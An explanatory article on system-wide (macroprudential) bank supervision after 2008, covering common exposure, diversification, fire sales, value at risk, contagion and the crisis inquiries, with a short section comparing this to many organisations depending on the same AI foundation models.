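# System-wide bank supervision after 2008 and what it suggests for AI models shared by many organisations

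## What is the difference between supervising banks and supervising the banking system?

Microprudential supervision aims to keep each financial firm sound, while macroprudential supervision aims to limit the damage from distress across the financial system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors focused mainly on individual firms, and governments have since expanded macroprudential supervision alongside that work. Supervisors can find each bank sound even when the system is at risk, because firms that each look safe can still fail together. A similar problem may now be developing outside finance, where thousands of organisations build products and routines on a handful of artificial intelligence models that they did not make.

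### Capital, leverage and the supervisor's work

A bank pays for its loans and other assets mostly with other people's money, in the form of deposits and borrowing. The rest belongs to the bank's owners and is called capital. The Bank of England's *What is capital?* describes it as a cushion because it absorbs losses first. A bank with £100 of loans might have £95 of deposits and £5 of capital. If £3 of the loans go bad, the owners lose £3 and the depositors lose nothing. If £6 go bad, the capital is gone and the bank owes more than it owns. Leverage is the size of a bank's assets relative to its capital, which is 20 to 1 in this example. The higher the leverage, the smaller the loss that ruins the bank.

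Regulators require euro-area banks to hold high-quality capital worth at least 3% of their total exposures, however safe those exposures are, as ECB Banking Supervision's *Leverage ratio Pillar 2 requirement* explains. That caps leverage at about 33 to 1. The 3% rule is a backstop to more demanding requirements, under which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. In early 2026 the largest euro-area banks had core capital worth 15.99% of their risk-weighted assets, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *ECB publishes supervisory banking statistics on significant institutions* (2026).

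A supervisor is a public authority with the power to examine firms and require changes. The duties listed in ECB Banking Supervision's *Overview of our supervisory activities* give a fair idea of the job. The supervisor licenses banks, vets their top managers and inspects the models they use to calculate their capital requirements. It runs stress tests, which calculate what firms would lose in a specified bad scenario. It also writes an assessment of each bank's risks and can order the bank to fix the weaknesses. Nearly all of these duties concern one bank at a time, so a supervisor could do most of them well for every bank in the country without asking how many had made the same bet.

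### Crockett's distinction

Andrew Crockett explained this difference to an international conference of banking supervisors in Basel in September 2000, in a speech titled *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*. He was then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Crockett defined the two approaches by their aims, since their instruments can be the same. The microprudential aim is to limit the likelihood that any individual institution fails, and he thought protecting depositors was the best justification for it. The macroprudential aim is to limit the cost to the economy when significant parts of the financial system get into distress.

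People often describe the macroprudential aim as limiting systemic risk, which is the risk that the whole system stops doing its job, not just that one of its parts fails. Much of a banking system's job is to move money from savers to those who can use it. When that stops, even people who never lost a deposit bear some of the cost. Crockett cited estimates by the International Monetary Fund that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of national output in more than a dozen cases over the previous 15 years. He said that depositors may have got their money back, but they lost more in other ways.

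He asked his audience to think of the financial system as a portfolio of securities, each representing an institution. Someone who owns 40 different shares cares about the value of the whole holding. One share can collapse without much harm, provided the other 39 do not fall with it. A macroprudential supervisor looks at banks in this way, and so needs to know how closely their performance is correlated. A microprudential supervisor gives each bank equal and separate weight, and so has no reason to ask about that correlation.

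Crockett then applied this picture to the probability of insolvency that a supervisor will tolerate. The microprudential supervisor works from the bottom up, giving every bank the same target, and the safety of the system is the combined result. The macroprudential supervisor works from the top down and first decides what probability of a systemic crisis is tolerable. That probability has to be lower than the one tolerated for any single bank's failure, because a crisis costs so much more. The supervisor then judges how far the banks' troubles would coincide and sets each bank's target accordingly, with stricter targets for banks whose failure would do more harm.

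Crockett said the macroprudential approach could require more or less capital in total, depending on the size of the institutions and the correlation of their exposures. It certainly changes how the requirement is distributed among banks. In 2000 he described higher capital requirements for the more important banks as a complicated and controversial possibility. Such requirements are now routine. The Bank of England explains that the rules have become far stricter for the world's biggest banks because a loss at one of them would do the economy more harm.

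### The maxim and what is wrong with it

Crockett took the sentence "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound" to sum up the microprudential outlook. He argued that a supervisor who follows it may strive for too much and may also deliver too little.

A supervisor who tries to prevent every bank failure is attempting too much, since the occasional failure is not the problem. Trying to prevent them all protects badly run banks and weakens the pressure on owners and lenders to watch what a bank does with their money. Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, argued in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003) that supervisors drift this way partly because any failure, however unimportant to the economy, can damage their reputation. He warned that such overprotection could eventually produce the instability it was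 supposed to prevent, as people stop guarding against losses they expect someone else to bear.

Crockett also charged the maxim with delivering too little. He conceded that it is a truism at one level, since there would be no crisis if every bank could survive whatever was coming. But what banks have to survive depends partly on what they do. In a recession, a single bank naturally tightens its lending standards. If all banks tighten at once, businesses that would have survived on credit fail, the recession deepens, and each bank's existing loans get worse. Selling assets into a falling market works the same way, since the sales push prices down further for everyone who still holds them. Crockett called such cases fallacies of composition, in which people wrongly infer that a whole is safe because each part is safe.

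A microprudential supervisor treats the economy and asset prices as what economists call "exogenous", or determined outside the banks, while a macroprudential supervisor treats them as partly "endogenous", or produced by the banks' collective behaviour. The disagreement over the maxim is about where risk comes from. The maxim holds if risk comes from outside the banks, because a supervisor can then measure soundness bank by bank. But if the banks help to create the risk, a supervisor cannot certify one bank without a view of what all the others will do.

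The conflict also arises in practice. Crockett remarked that a supervisor would hardly tell a bank that, for the sake of the system, it should not tighten its lending. Borio recalled a dispute in the United States in the early 1990s, when one supervisory agency was pressing banks to be stricter about real estate and the Federal Reserve worried about how this would affect overall risk. Each agency's position was sensible given the question it was asking.

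### Why comparison with peers can mislead

Supervisors commonly compare a bank with a group of similar banks and look hardest at whichever one stands out. This helps them find a bank that is run worse than its peers, but it is a poor way to find a mistake that all of them share. As Crockett put it, "deviations from average behaviour assume that the average is correct". If nearly every bank in a country has lent heavily against property at inflated prices, supervisors using this method would look hardest at a bank that held back.

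Managers have their own reasons to stay near the average, including, according to Crockett, the fear of being left behind and the hope of limiting the blame if things go wrong. Three years later, Borio still described supervisors' widespread use of peer comparison as microprudential, because the benchmark is average performance, regardless of what that average implies for the system.

The difference matters because Borio judged that the much more serious crises arose from common exposure, meaning the dependence of many organisations on the same thing, so that one event hurts them all. He put the banking crises of Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia in this group. He accepted that trouble can also start at a single firm and spread to others through the links between them, a process known as contagion. A supervisor who kept each firm sound would stop that kind of crisis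 at its source. Possible examples were the failures of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 and of Barings.

In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (2006), Malcolm Knight, Crockett's successor at the BIS, extended the claim back to the years before the First World War, arguing that the costliest crises had typically come from shared exposures to the wider economy. Crockett, Knight and Borio all worked for the BIS and were making the same case, which they based more on a reading of history than on measurement. Borio did point to some supporting evidence in research on Austrian banks by Elsinger and colleagues.

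### Where the word came from

The idea was already two decades old when Crockett spoke. *The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traced the word to the minutes of a meeting on 28 and 29 June 1979 of the Cooke Committee, the forerunner of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Banks were lending rapidly to developing countries, and the committee was discussing what data to collect. Its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, said that microprudential problems could at some point become "what could be called macro-prudential ones".

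A Bank of England paper that October gave examples. Each bank's lending might seem to be growing at a sustainable rate when total lending was not. Banks might also judge a loan to a government by how such loans had performed in the past, and miss the government's broader risk as a borrower.

The word was slow to enter public use, partly for reasons of tact. A working party used it seven times in a 14-page report to central bank governors in 1980. The first draft of the governors' public statement also used it, but Clement records that the sentence was cut because some felt it might suggest that supervisors had been doing inadequate work. The word first appeared in a public document in 1986.

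*Tower of Contrarian Thinking* (Baker, 2020) found that even after Crockett's speech, between 2000 and 2008, key technical committees and some national supervisors, especially in the United States, did not accept significant parts of the macroprudential framework. The crisis changed that within months. Clement's internet search found about 5,000 uses of the word "macroprudential" from 2000 to 2007, and 123,000 from January 2008 to the time Clement was writing. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the approach in 2009.

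### Build-up over time, and spread across firms

*Implementing a macroprudential framework* (Borio, 2010) divides the macroprudential task into two dimensions. The time dimension concerns how risk in the whole system grows and shrinks over the years. In a boom, credit is easy, asset prices rise and few borrowers default, so the usual indicators show little danger even as banks and borrowers take on the commitments that later ruin them. The remedy is to have banks build up capital in good years, when it is cheap to raise, and let them run it down in bad ones.

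The cross-sectional dimension concerns how risk is spread across firms at one moment. Many firms could fail together because they hold similar exposures or depend on one another. To address this, supervisors set each firm's requirements according to how much it contributes to the risk of the whole system.

Borio argued that the cross-sectional dimension covers smaller institutions as well as very large banks. Institutions that are each too small to matter can be "systemically important as a group" if their exposures are similar enough. He noted that the largest banks did not cause the turmoil in the American banking crisis of the Great Depression. A supervisor who watches only the largest banks would miss a crisis of that sort.

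### The same question about AI

Groups of small organisations that share one large dependency are now common outside banking. The dependency can be a foundation model, which is a large AI model that many organisations build different products on. The company that develops the model and supplies it to others is the provider, and an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is a deployer. For instance, Anthropic is the provider of the foundation model Claude Opus 5. An insurer that uses Claude Opus 5 to sort incoming claims is a deployer, and so is a law firm that uses it to search contracts.

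Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computing press, gives the times of AI service failures on 3 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 and two other Anthropic models slowed sharply from 15:23 Slovenian time. Anthropic found the fault within 15 minutes but did not have a fix in place until 18:16. Users of xAI's Grok began to report failures at 15:45. OpenAI's ChatGPT became slow and unstable at 16:43 and did not fully recover until 18:55.

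Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages of one service are common, but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. The providers identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or a sign of a shared dependency nobody had seen, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The harm seems to have been modest, and Monitor remarked with some surprise that the world had not stopped.

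By that afternoon, the insurer might have tested Claude Opus 5 on its own claims, found the error rate acceptable, and arranged to switch to ChatGPT if Claude failed. A careful examiner would have approved all of this. But the insurer could not have known how many other organisations relied on the same model or had chosen the same substitute. An outage is at least obvious. If the model misjudged a certain kind of document, each deployer might see a few odd results, and no one would see the pattern. This leaves open who should check the combined risk when thousands of deployers each check their own use of one model.

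## How can every bank look safe while the system is not?

Two countries whose banks are equally safe individually can face very different risks of a collapse of the whole banking system.

### Common exposure

Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, ten or more banks will fail in the same year about once in 13 million years, which a supervisor could reasonably ignore.

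Now suppose that all 100 banks have lent heavily against commercial property. Each year there is a 0.5% chance of a property crash, in which each bank has an 80% chance of failing. This adds 0.4 percentage points to every bank's yearly risk. Suppose also that the banks have become better run in other ways, which lowers their yearly risk of failing for other reasons to about 0.6%. Each bank still has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, but ten or more now fail together about once in 200 years, because a crash typically ruins about 80 of them.

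No bank's own figure has changed, and the country still loses one bank a year on average. But for any two banks, the chance that the second fails in a year when the first does has risen from 1% to about 32%. Neither bank would report that number, because it describes the pair.

Past experience doesn't help much either. There is a 90% chance that 20 years will pass without a crash. In those quiet years, the country with the property loans loses 0.6 banks a year on average, while the country with independent banks loses one. Anyone comparing the two records would probably conclude that the more dangerous system was safer.

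### Diversification that makes banks alike

Banks can acquire a common exposure by following the standard advice to diversify. A loss on one asset does less harm to a bank that spreads its money over several, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they end up holding the same assets.

Suppose there are two banks and two independent assets. Each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing £5 and a 2% chance of losing £10. A bank fails if it loses more than £4. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

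If each bank instead holds half of each asset, a £5 loss on one asset costs each bank only £2.50, which it survives. A bank then fails only if one asset loses £10 or both lose at least £5, which has a probability of 4.6%. But because the banks now have identical holdings, they fail together, so the probability that both fail is also 4.6%. Sharing the assets has more than halved each bank's risk of failure but more than quadrupled the risk that both fail.

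The chance that exactly one bank fails is 18% when each holds one asset, and zero when both hold a mix. Mixed holdings are better for society if losing both banks costs less than five times as much as losing one, and worse if it costs more. Mixing changes how the banks share their combined loss, but not its size.

Wagner's *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010) gives the general argument. In its model, an asset's final value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum, *s*, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than a threshold, *d*. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates the result for two banks and two assets. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability *d*/*s*, and both fail with probability *d*²/*s*². If each bank holds half of each asset, their holdings are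 identical, so they fail together, with probability 2*d*²/*s*². If *d* is a tenth of *s*, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 2% but doubles the risk that both fail from 1% to 2%.

Mixing assets raises the joint risk because it adds cases in which both banks fail. Banks with separate assets both fail only when both assets end up below the threshold. Banks with mixed assets both fail whenever the average is below it, which includes cases where one asset is almost worthless and the other is just above the threshold, so a bank holding only the second would have survived. Wagner concluded that if a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer desirable.

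In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the Oxford zoologist Robert May extended the argument to any number of banks. They imagined *N* independent assets, each with a small probability ε of ruining a bank that holds nothing else. If each of *N* banks holds a different asset, all of them fail with probability ε^*N*. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the probability that any one bank fails is *N*^*N* ε^*N* / *N*!, which is also the probability that they all fail. With five banks and ε at 10%, the risk of total collapse rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,800.

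With those numbers, most people would still choose the mixture, because each bank's own risk drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3,800. So the formula alone is a weak argument against diversification. Mixing is more dangerous when a single asset can lose enough to ruin everyone who holds a share of it. In the example with two banks, a £10 loss on just one asset accounts for 3.6 of the 4.6 percentage points.

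Haldane and May drew on work by Nicholas Beale and colleagues, published later in 2011 as *Individual versus systemic risk and the regulator's dilemma*. The dilemma is that the holdings that suit each bank are not the ones that best protect the system. Beale and colleagues found that, in their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depended mostly on how much risk the banks took and how much their holdings differed. They suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways. Suppose there were four assets like the two above, and one bank split its holdings equally between the first two while the other did the same with the last two. Each bank would still have a 4.6% chance of failing, but the chance of both failing would be only 0.2%.

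Supervising firms individually can increase the risk to the system as a whole. Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?*, modelled financial institutions with and without a capital requirement. In the model, the requirement made each institution take less risk but strengthened the systemic linkage between them.

Haldane and May describe how, in the years before 2008, banks relied increasingly on borrowing in the money markets and on complex securities made from bundles of loans, and managed the resulting risks with the same kind of model. Each choice was rational for the bank that made it, but "homogeneity bred fragility". Haldane and May offered only tentative evidence that the banks' similarity caused the harm. The five largest banks had become more concentrated in their assets over ten years and were in trouble, while the five largest hedge funds were less concentrated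 and in much less trouble.

### Fire sales

Banks that suffer losses together can also make those losses worse by how they respond. One way is a fire sale, in which forced selling pushes down an asset's price and causes losses for its other holders.

Suppose again that a bank has £100 of assets and £5 of capital, and that its lenders will not accept leverage above 20 to 1. If bad news lowers the price of its assets by 1%, the bank has £99 of assets and £4 of capital, and its leverage is almost 25 to 1. To get back to 20 to 1 it can keep only £80 of assets, so it has to sell £19 worth, about a fifth of what it owns.

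One bank could probably do this without moving the market. But suppose many banks hold the same assets and have the same limit, and buyers become scarcer as prices fall, so each round of selling lowers the price by another 1%.

| Round | Cause of the 1% price fall | Capital left | Assets the bank can keep | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad news | £4.00 | £80.00 | £19.00 |
| 2 | Sales in round 1 | £3.20 | £64.00 | £15.20 |
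| 3 | Sales in round 2 | £2.56 | £51.20 | £12.16 |

After three rounds the price has fallen by about 3% and each bank has lost nearly half its capital. Each lost £1 from the bad news and another £1.44 from the banks' own selling. The outcome depends heavily on how much sales move prices. If £19 of sales per bank lowered the price by only half a percent, and smaller sales lowered it proportionately less, the rounds of selling would shrink quickly and the price would fall by less than 2% in total.

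A bank's funding also matters, because it determines whether the bank can wait for prices to recover. Persaud (2009), in *Macro-Prudential Regulation*, argued that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, and other casualties of the crisis might well have survived with the same assets if they had borrowed for longer periods. A bank that must renew its borrowing every month may have to sell a security at whatever price it can get, while a pension fund can hold on to the same security. Persaud therefore thought it a mistake to label an asset safe or risky without asking who holds it.

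Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compared such self-made risk to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge on 10 June 2000. Thousands of people crowded onto the new footbridge, which swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they fall into step is practically zero. But when the bridge moved slightly, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the engineers found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more joined them.

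Danielsson and Shin saw the same process in the 1998 crisis at Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund. LTCM bought riskier or less easily traded assets and bet against similar but safer ones, expecting the two prices to converge. Its success attracted imitators, including the trading desks of big investment banks. As they crowded in, profit margins shrank and the traders used more leverage to compensate. Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk in July 1998, and the unwinding of such trades moved prices against everyone who still held them. Lenders demanded more collateral from traders with losses, who had to sell, and prices moved further. Danielsson and Shin argued that with so much copying and leverage, a small shock was bound to set off the crisis eventually.

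A similar rush seems to have happened in August 2007 among funds that bought some American shares and bet against others, a strategy meant to be unaffected by moves in the whole market. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of such a strategy from 3 to 14 August with the price path that a model predicts when all holders sell at once.

Loops like these help explain how a fairly contained loss became a global crisis. Brunnermeier noted in *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* that banks wrote down several hundred billion dollars of bad mortgage-related loans, while American shares lost $8 trillion in value between October 2007 and October 2008. Fire sales cannot account for the whole gap, since investors also had good reason to expect a recession.

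### Shared risk models

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate, usually based on past prices, of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's daily VaR at the 99% level is £1 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. In the mid-1990s regulators began to let banks use VaR to work out how much capital they needed to cover market losses. Banks also use it to set limits for their traders.

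A simple value-at-risk (VaR) calculation multiplies the portfolio's value by the typical size of a daily price move and by 2.33, the factor for the 99% level if price moves follow a bell curve. Suppose a bank sets itself a VaR limit of £2.33 million. When prices typically move by 1% a day, it can hold £100 million of shares. After a long calm in which they typically move by 0.5%, it can hold £200 million and report the same VaR, even though it would lose twice as much in a crash.

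Then share prices fall by 5% in a day. The bank loses £10 million, more than four times its VaR, and its model updates its estimate of volatility. A common method is to square the previous estimate and the latest price move, average the two with a 94% weight on the previous estimate, and take the square root. This raises the estimate from 0.5% to about 1.3%, and the limit now allows only £76 million of shares. The bank still holds £190 million, so it has to sell £114 million, and so does every other bank with a similar portfolio, model and limit.

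A post from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR, 2018) distinguishes the perceived risk that such models calculate from the actual risk in the market. As a bubble grows, perceived risk falls while actual risk rises. When the bubble bursts, perceived risk rises sharply, even though much of the danger has already passed. The models therefore underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it afterwards. The Turner Review, the British regulator's report on the crisis, also discussed this failing of VaR.

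According to Danielsson and Shin, the deeper problem is that such models treat the market like a roulette wheel, where nobody's bet affects the spin. They thought poker was a better comparison, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. They accepted that the roulette view works well enough when traders have varied positions and strategies, but it fails when many of them agree.

The group acting alike need not be large. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many American funds used portfolio insurance, which requires selling shares as their prices fall. Formal programmes of this kind covered about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value, although other investors used informal versions. Share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under the programmes, the funds should have sold $12 billion of shares over those days, but they sold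 only about $4 billion, so the market opened on Monday 19 October with a large backlog of sales. The American government's inquiry blamed such techniques for the size and speed of the crash that day.

To prevent this kind of selling, supervisors have sometimes had to relax a rule meant to keep firms safe. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended the test for several weeks. They weakened it in the summer of 2002, when falling share prices again threatened to force insurers to sell.

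*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the loop between losses and forced sales. The financial firms in the model care only about average profit, not risk, but they must keep their value-at-risk (VaR) no higher than their capital. That constraint alone makes them behave as if they had become more cautious after a loss. While they have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices move less than the news would justify. When capital runs low, they sell, and prices move far more. Unrelated assets start to move together because the same firms are selling all of them, so diversification protects a bank least when it needs protection most. The model is an illustration that had not yet been fitted to data, so it cannot settle how much of the 2008 crisis came from VaR limits.

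VaR can also hide the harm diversification may do. Cadenas and colleagues accepted Wagner's mathematics but disputed the policy conclusion. They calculated that if banks and regulators judge risk by VaR, diversification lowers the risk both to each bank and to the system, so there is no longer a reason to discourage it. This fairly describes how people who use VaR would see the choice, but VaR measures the size of a loss, and Wagner was worried about the extra harm when two banks fail together. A regulator who relied on VaR would approve the diversification without weighing that harm.

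### Contagion through lending

Trouble can also spread by contagion. Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause losses at others that never held its bad assets.

Suppose a failed bank cannot repay £12 that it borrowed equally from other banks, each of which has £5 of capital. If there are two lenders, each loses £6 and fails, but if there are four, each loses £3 and survives. Even when the two lenders fail, their capital absorbs £10 of the loss, and they pass on only £2 to those who lent to them. The loss therefore shrinks as it passes from bank to bank, unless the bankruptcies destroy a lot of value.

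Haldane and May found the same tendency in a model where every bank has the same number of lenders. When a failing bank has more lenders, each loses less and the trouble is less likely to spread, but if it does spread, it reaches more banks. They considered shocks to asset prices, which grow as more banks fail, almost surely more important than these losses to lenders.

The evidence mostly supports that ranking. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) used data on all Austrian banks and found that similarity between the banks' portfolios was a bigger source of systemic risk than contagion. Contagion was rare but could still wipe out a major part of the system. *Asset Commonality in US Banks and Financial Stability* (Cleveland Fed, 2019) reports that studies commonly find that real banking systems withstand shocks through the lending network fairly well. These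 studies often had to estimate the network because even regulators could not always see who had lent to whom.

Besides losses on unpaid loans, contagion can spread when a frightened bank stops lending to other banks or demands its money back sooner. Those banks then have less cash and may do the same to others. Haldane and May noted that this kind of shock, unlike losses on unpaid loans, does not weaken as it spreads, and that many people considered it the most important feature of the 2008 crisis. Banks found able to absorb one another's unpaid debts could still collapse in this way.

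A supervisor needs one kind of information to find contagion and another to find common exposure. A complete record of who has lent to whom would show how one bank's failure could reach another, but it would miss the common exposure of two banks that own the same securities and have never dealt with each other. To find that, the supervisor has to compare what the banks hold, and preferably also the rules that would make them sell.

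### Why no bank pays to reduce the shared risk

Even a bank that understood all this would have little reason to act on it. Persaud's economic case for regulation is that a financial crisis costs society far more than it costs individual banks, so they have too little reason to prevent one.

If one of the two banks with mixed holdings sells its half of the second asset and goes back to holding only the first, the probability that both banks fail drops from 4.6% to 2.8%, which is good for the public. But that bank's own probability of failure rises from 4.6% to 10%. Its owners would object, and so would a supervisor whose job was to keep that bank sound.

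A bank faces a similar choice in a fire sale. If it holds its assets while others sell, prices fall anyway and it takes the loss on a larger holding, so it would do better to sell first. It could also hold extra capital in good times to avoid having to sell in bad ones, but shareholders may not reward it for doing so. Persaud pointed out that HSBC and J.P. Morgan, which came through the crisis comparatively well, had lower share prices relative to their profits than Northern Rock, Bear Stearns, Fortis and Lehman Brothers. This is only a handful of banks, but the comparison suggests that investors had been paying more for the fragile ones.

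VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* recommended that banks hold more capital if their profits or share prices move closely with the rest of the sector. Each bank could then choose the cheapest way to become different. However, these correlations tend to rise in a crisis, so a simple version of the rule would require more capital just when banks were least able to raise it. Even so, such a charge would give each bank its own reason to reduce the shared risk. Banks otherwise lack one, because each would bear the whole cost of being different and share the benefit with everyone else.

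## What did the official inquiries say supervisors missed before 2008?

The official inquiries into the 2008 crisis mostly agreed that supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and missed how much risk the firms shared. They disagreed about why. One explanation is that supervisors lacked the data to see the shared risk. Another is that nobody had the duty to look for it or the powers to reduce it. A third is that some people saw the danger and gave warnings that others ignored. A rival view is that much of the damage came from bad management and thin capital at particular firms, which ordinary bank supervisors should have caught.

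Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Better reporting would help if the authorities lacked only data, but it would do little if they had the figures and chose not to act.

### The belief that risk had spread out

Banks traditionally kept the loans they made. By 2006 they were bundling many of them, especially mortgages, into securities and selling these to investors, a practice called securitisation. They were also buying credit derivatives, contracts under which someone else covers the loss if a borrower defaults. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member countries, wrote of a "growing recognition" that this dispersal of credit risk had made the financial system "more resilient". Salon's *Brother, can you spare some credit?* (2006) explained the theory that the more widely the system spreads risk, the less likely a single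 shock is to set off a widespread credit crisis.

The IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, had accepted the claim on 27 March that risk had spread to a more diverse group of investors. But according to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006), the directors cautioned that the new markets had grown up in good times and had not yet faced a severe downturn. They also said there was too little information to track where the risks had gone.

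The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), found that most of the staff who reviewed the claim, the IMF's management and many Board members were privately unconvinced by it. The IMF published it anyway. Three years after its publication, Adair Turner, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), reprinted it in *The Turner Review* (FSA, 2009) as an example of the conventional wisdom that had turned out to be wrong.

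According to *What happened to risk dispersion?*, the market turmoil of late 2007 revealed that major firms had largely moved risks among their own business lines and unintentionally concentrated them on their own balance sheets. For instance, one part of a bank could sell a bundle of mortgages while another part bought securities backed by similar loans.

### Did supervisors lack the data?

In October 2008 the European Commission asked a panel led by Jacques de Larosière to advise it on financial supervision. The de Larosière Group reported in February 2009 that people had known little about how large the credit risks were or who bore them. The market was too opaque for anyone to verify whether securitisation had spread the risk or concentrated it again in less visible places. As losses mounted on American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from July 2007, banks could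 not tell which other banks were exposed, and they stopped trusting one another.

The group wrote that supervisors also frequently lacked important information about how much financial firms worldwide were borrowing. In some cases they had not insisted on getting it, and they did not seem to share it properly with their counterparts abroad. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by the US Congress, gave an American example in its January 2011 report. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still seeking information about the exposures created by Lehman's derivatives contracts.

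Some of the numbers that firms and supervisors did have were misleading. Turner pointed out that value at risk (VaR), the standard estimate of trading losses, was low in the spring of 2007, when "the system was fraught with huge systemic risk". Many estimates used only 12 months or so of past prices. He wanted banks to use a much longer record, and he questioned whether past patterns are a sound guide to economic life at all.

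Even with a longer record, a bank cannot learn from its own data how other banks will react to a shock. Turner therefore suggested that regulators design some stress tests themselves and include the harm that other banks' likely responses would do to a bank. The de Larosière Group also criticised the banks' own tests for too often using mild or wrong assumptions. No bank had expected lending between banks to freeze completely.

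The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office accepted that missing data was a problem, but not a core reason for the IMF's failure to give warning. Staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, leverage, risky securities and household finances. In April 2008, without any additional access to data, the IMF estimated that the financial sector could lose as much as $1 trillion. Senior officials in some rich countries called this alarmist. By the time of the de Larosière report ten months later, banks and insurers had written off more than €1 trillion.

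The danger was especially easy to see in Iceland, where the banking sector grew between 2003 and 2007 from about the size of annual national output to almost ten times that size. IMF staff noted this in 2007 but did not treat it as an urgent weakness, and described the country's medium-term prospects as "enviable". One member of the Executive Board objected that Iceland was operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets.

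In 2009 IMF staff tried a new method for identifying vulnerable rich countries on data that had been available in 2006. It picked out the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as being at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the staff designed the method after they knew which countries had got into trouble.

The European group and the IMF's evaluators can both be right, because they had different data in mind. National totals for credit, debt and house prices were enough to suggest that something was badly wrong. But they could not show which institutions would take the losses, and this uncertainty made lenders panic. Better data about who held what would probably have done more to contain the crisis than to predict it.

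### Whose job was it?

In Britain the Bank of England set interest rates and the FSA supervised financial firms. According to Turner, neither took on the task of watching the system as a whole. The Bank concentrated on its inflation target. It also did some excellent analysis of financial stability, but nobody used it to change interest rates or regulation. The FSA, meanwhile, paid too much attention to individual institutions. Paul Tucker, by then a deputy governor of the Bank, said the problem had been "underlap" where people might have expected overlap.

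Turner considered this gap "far more important to the origins of the crisis" than any specific failure in supervising individual firms. That conclusion was convenient for him as chairman of the FSA, but he had taken the post only in 2008 and also criticised the FSA's past supervision in some detail.

A group of academics, officials and business people came to a similar view at a British Academy discussion on 17 June 2009. They were discussing why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was on its way, a question the Queen had asked on a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008. Besley and Hennessy (2009) set out the answer in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*. "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit," they wrote, and by the usual measures many were doing it well. One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. But most risk calculations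 covered only part of financial activity, and the parts added up to connected imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

This is the fallacy of composition that Crockett had described nine years earlier, now used to explain an actual crisis. The explanation also suited some of the people who gave it. Tucker and senior people from the Treasury and the FSA took part in the discussion, so the letter is partly the authorities' account of their own failure. The American commission, which took evidence from the firms, found far less good work to praise.

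The de Larosière Group showed that regulators and supervisors in many countries, not only Britain, had focused on individual institutions and paid too little attention to shocks that would hit many of them together.

But a body with a duty to watch the whole system can still miss the danger. The IMF is supposed to alert its members to risks to international financial stability, but its evaluators found that between 2004 and mid-2007 it did not warn them of the weaknesses that led to the crisis. Something like Turner's underlap existed inside the IMF, and a senior staff member told the evaluators that "the Fund operates as little fiefdoms". The *Global Financial Stability Report* identified many of the risks that later materialised, but the more optimistic *World Economic Outlook* set the tone for the IMF's public statements. Almost half of the survey respondents from the departments that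 advised individual countries said they seldom or never used the stability report.

The lack of a responsible authority explains much of the failure in Britain, where nobody was required to act on the Bank of England's analysis. It explains less of the failure at the IMF, whose staff were responsible for this work but divided it among departments that rarely shared their findings.

### Did the authorities have the powers?

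Besley and Hennessy pointed out that the common advice for central banks to restrain a boom assumes the authorities had the instruments to do so. Interest rates were the obvious one, but most policymakers believed they should use them to control inflation, which was low. Many also thought it better to deal with the damage after a bubble burst than to try to prevent the bubble. The United States had largely avoided a recession after technology shares crashed at the start of the decade, which seemed to prove them right.

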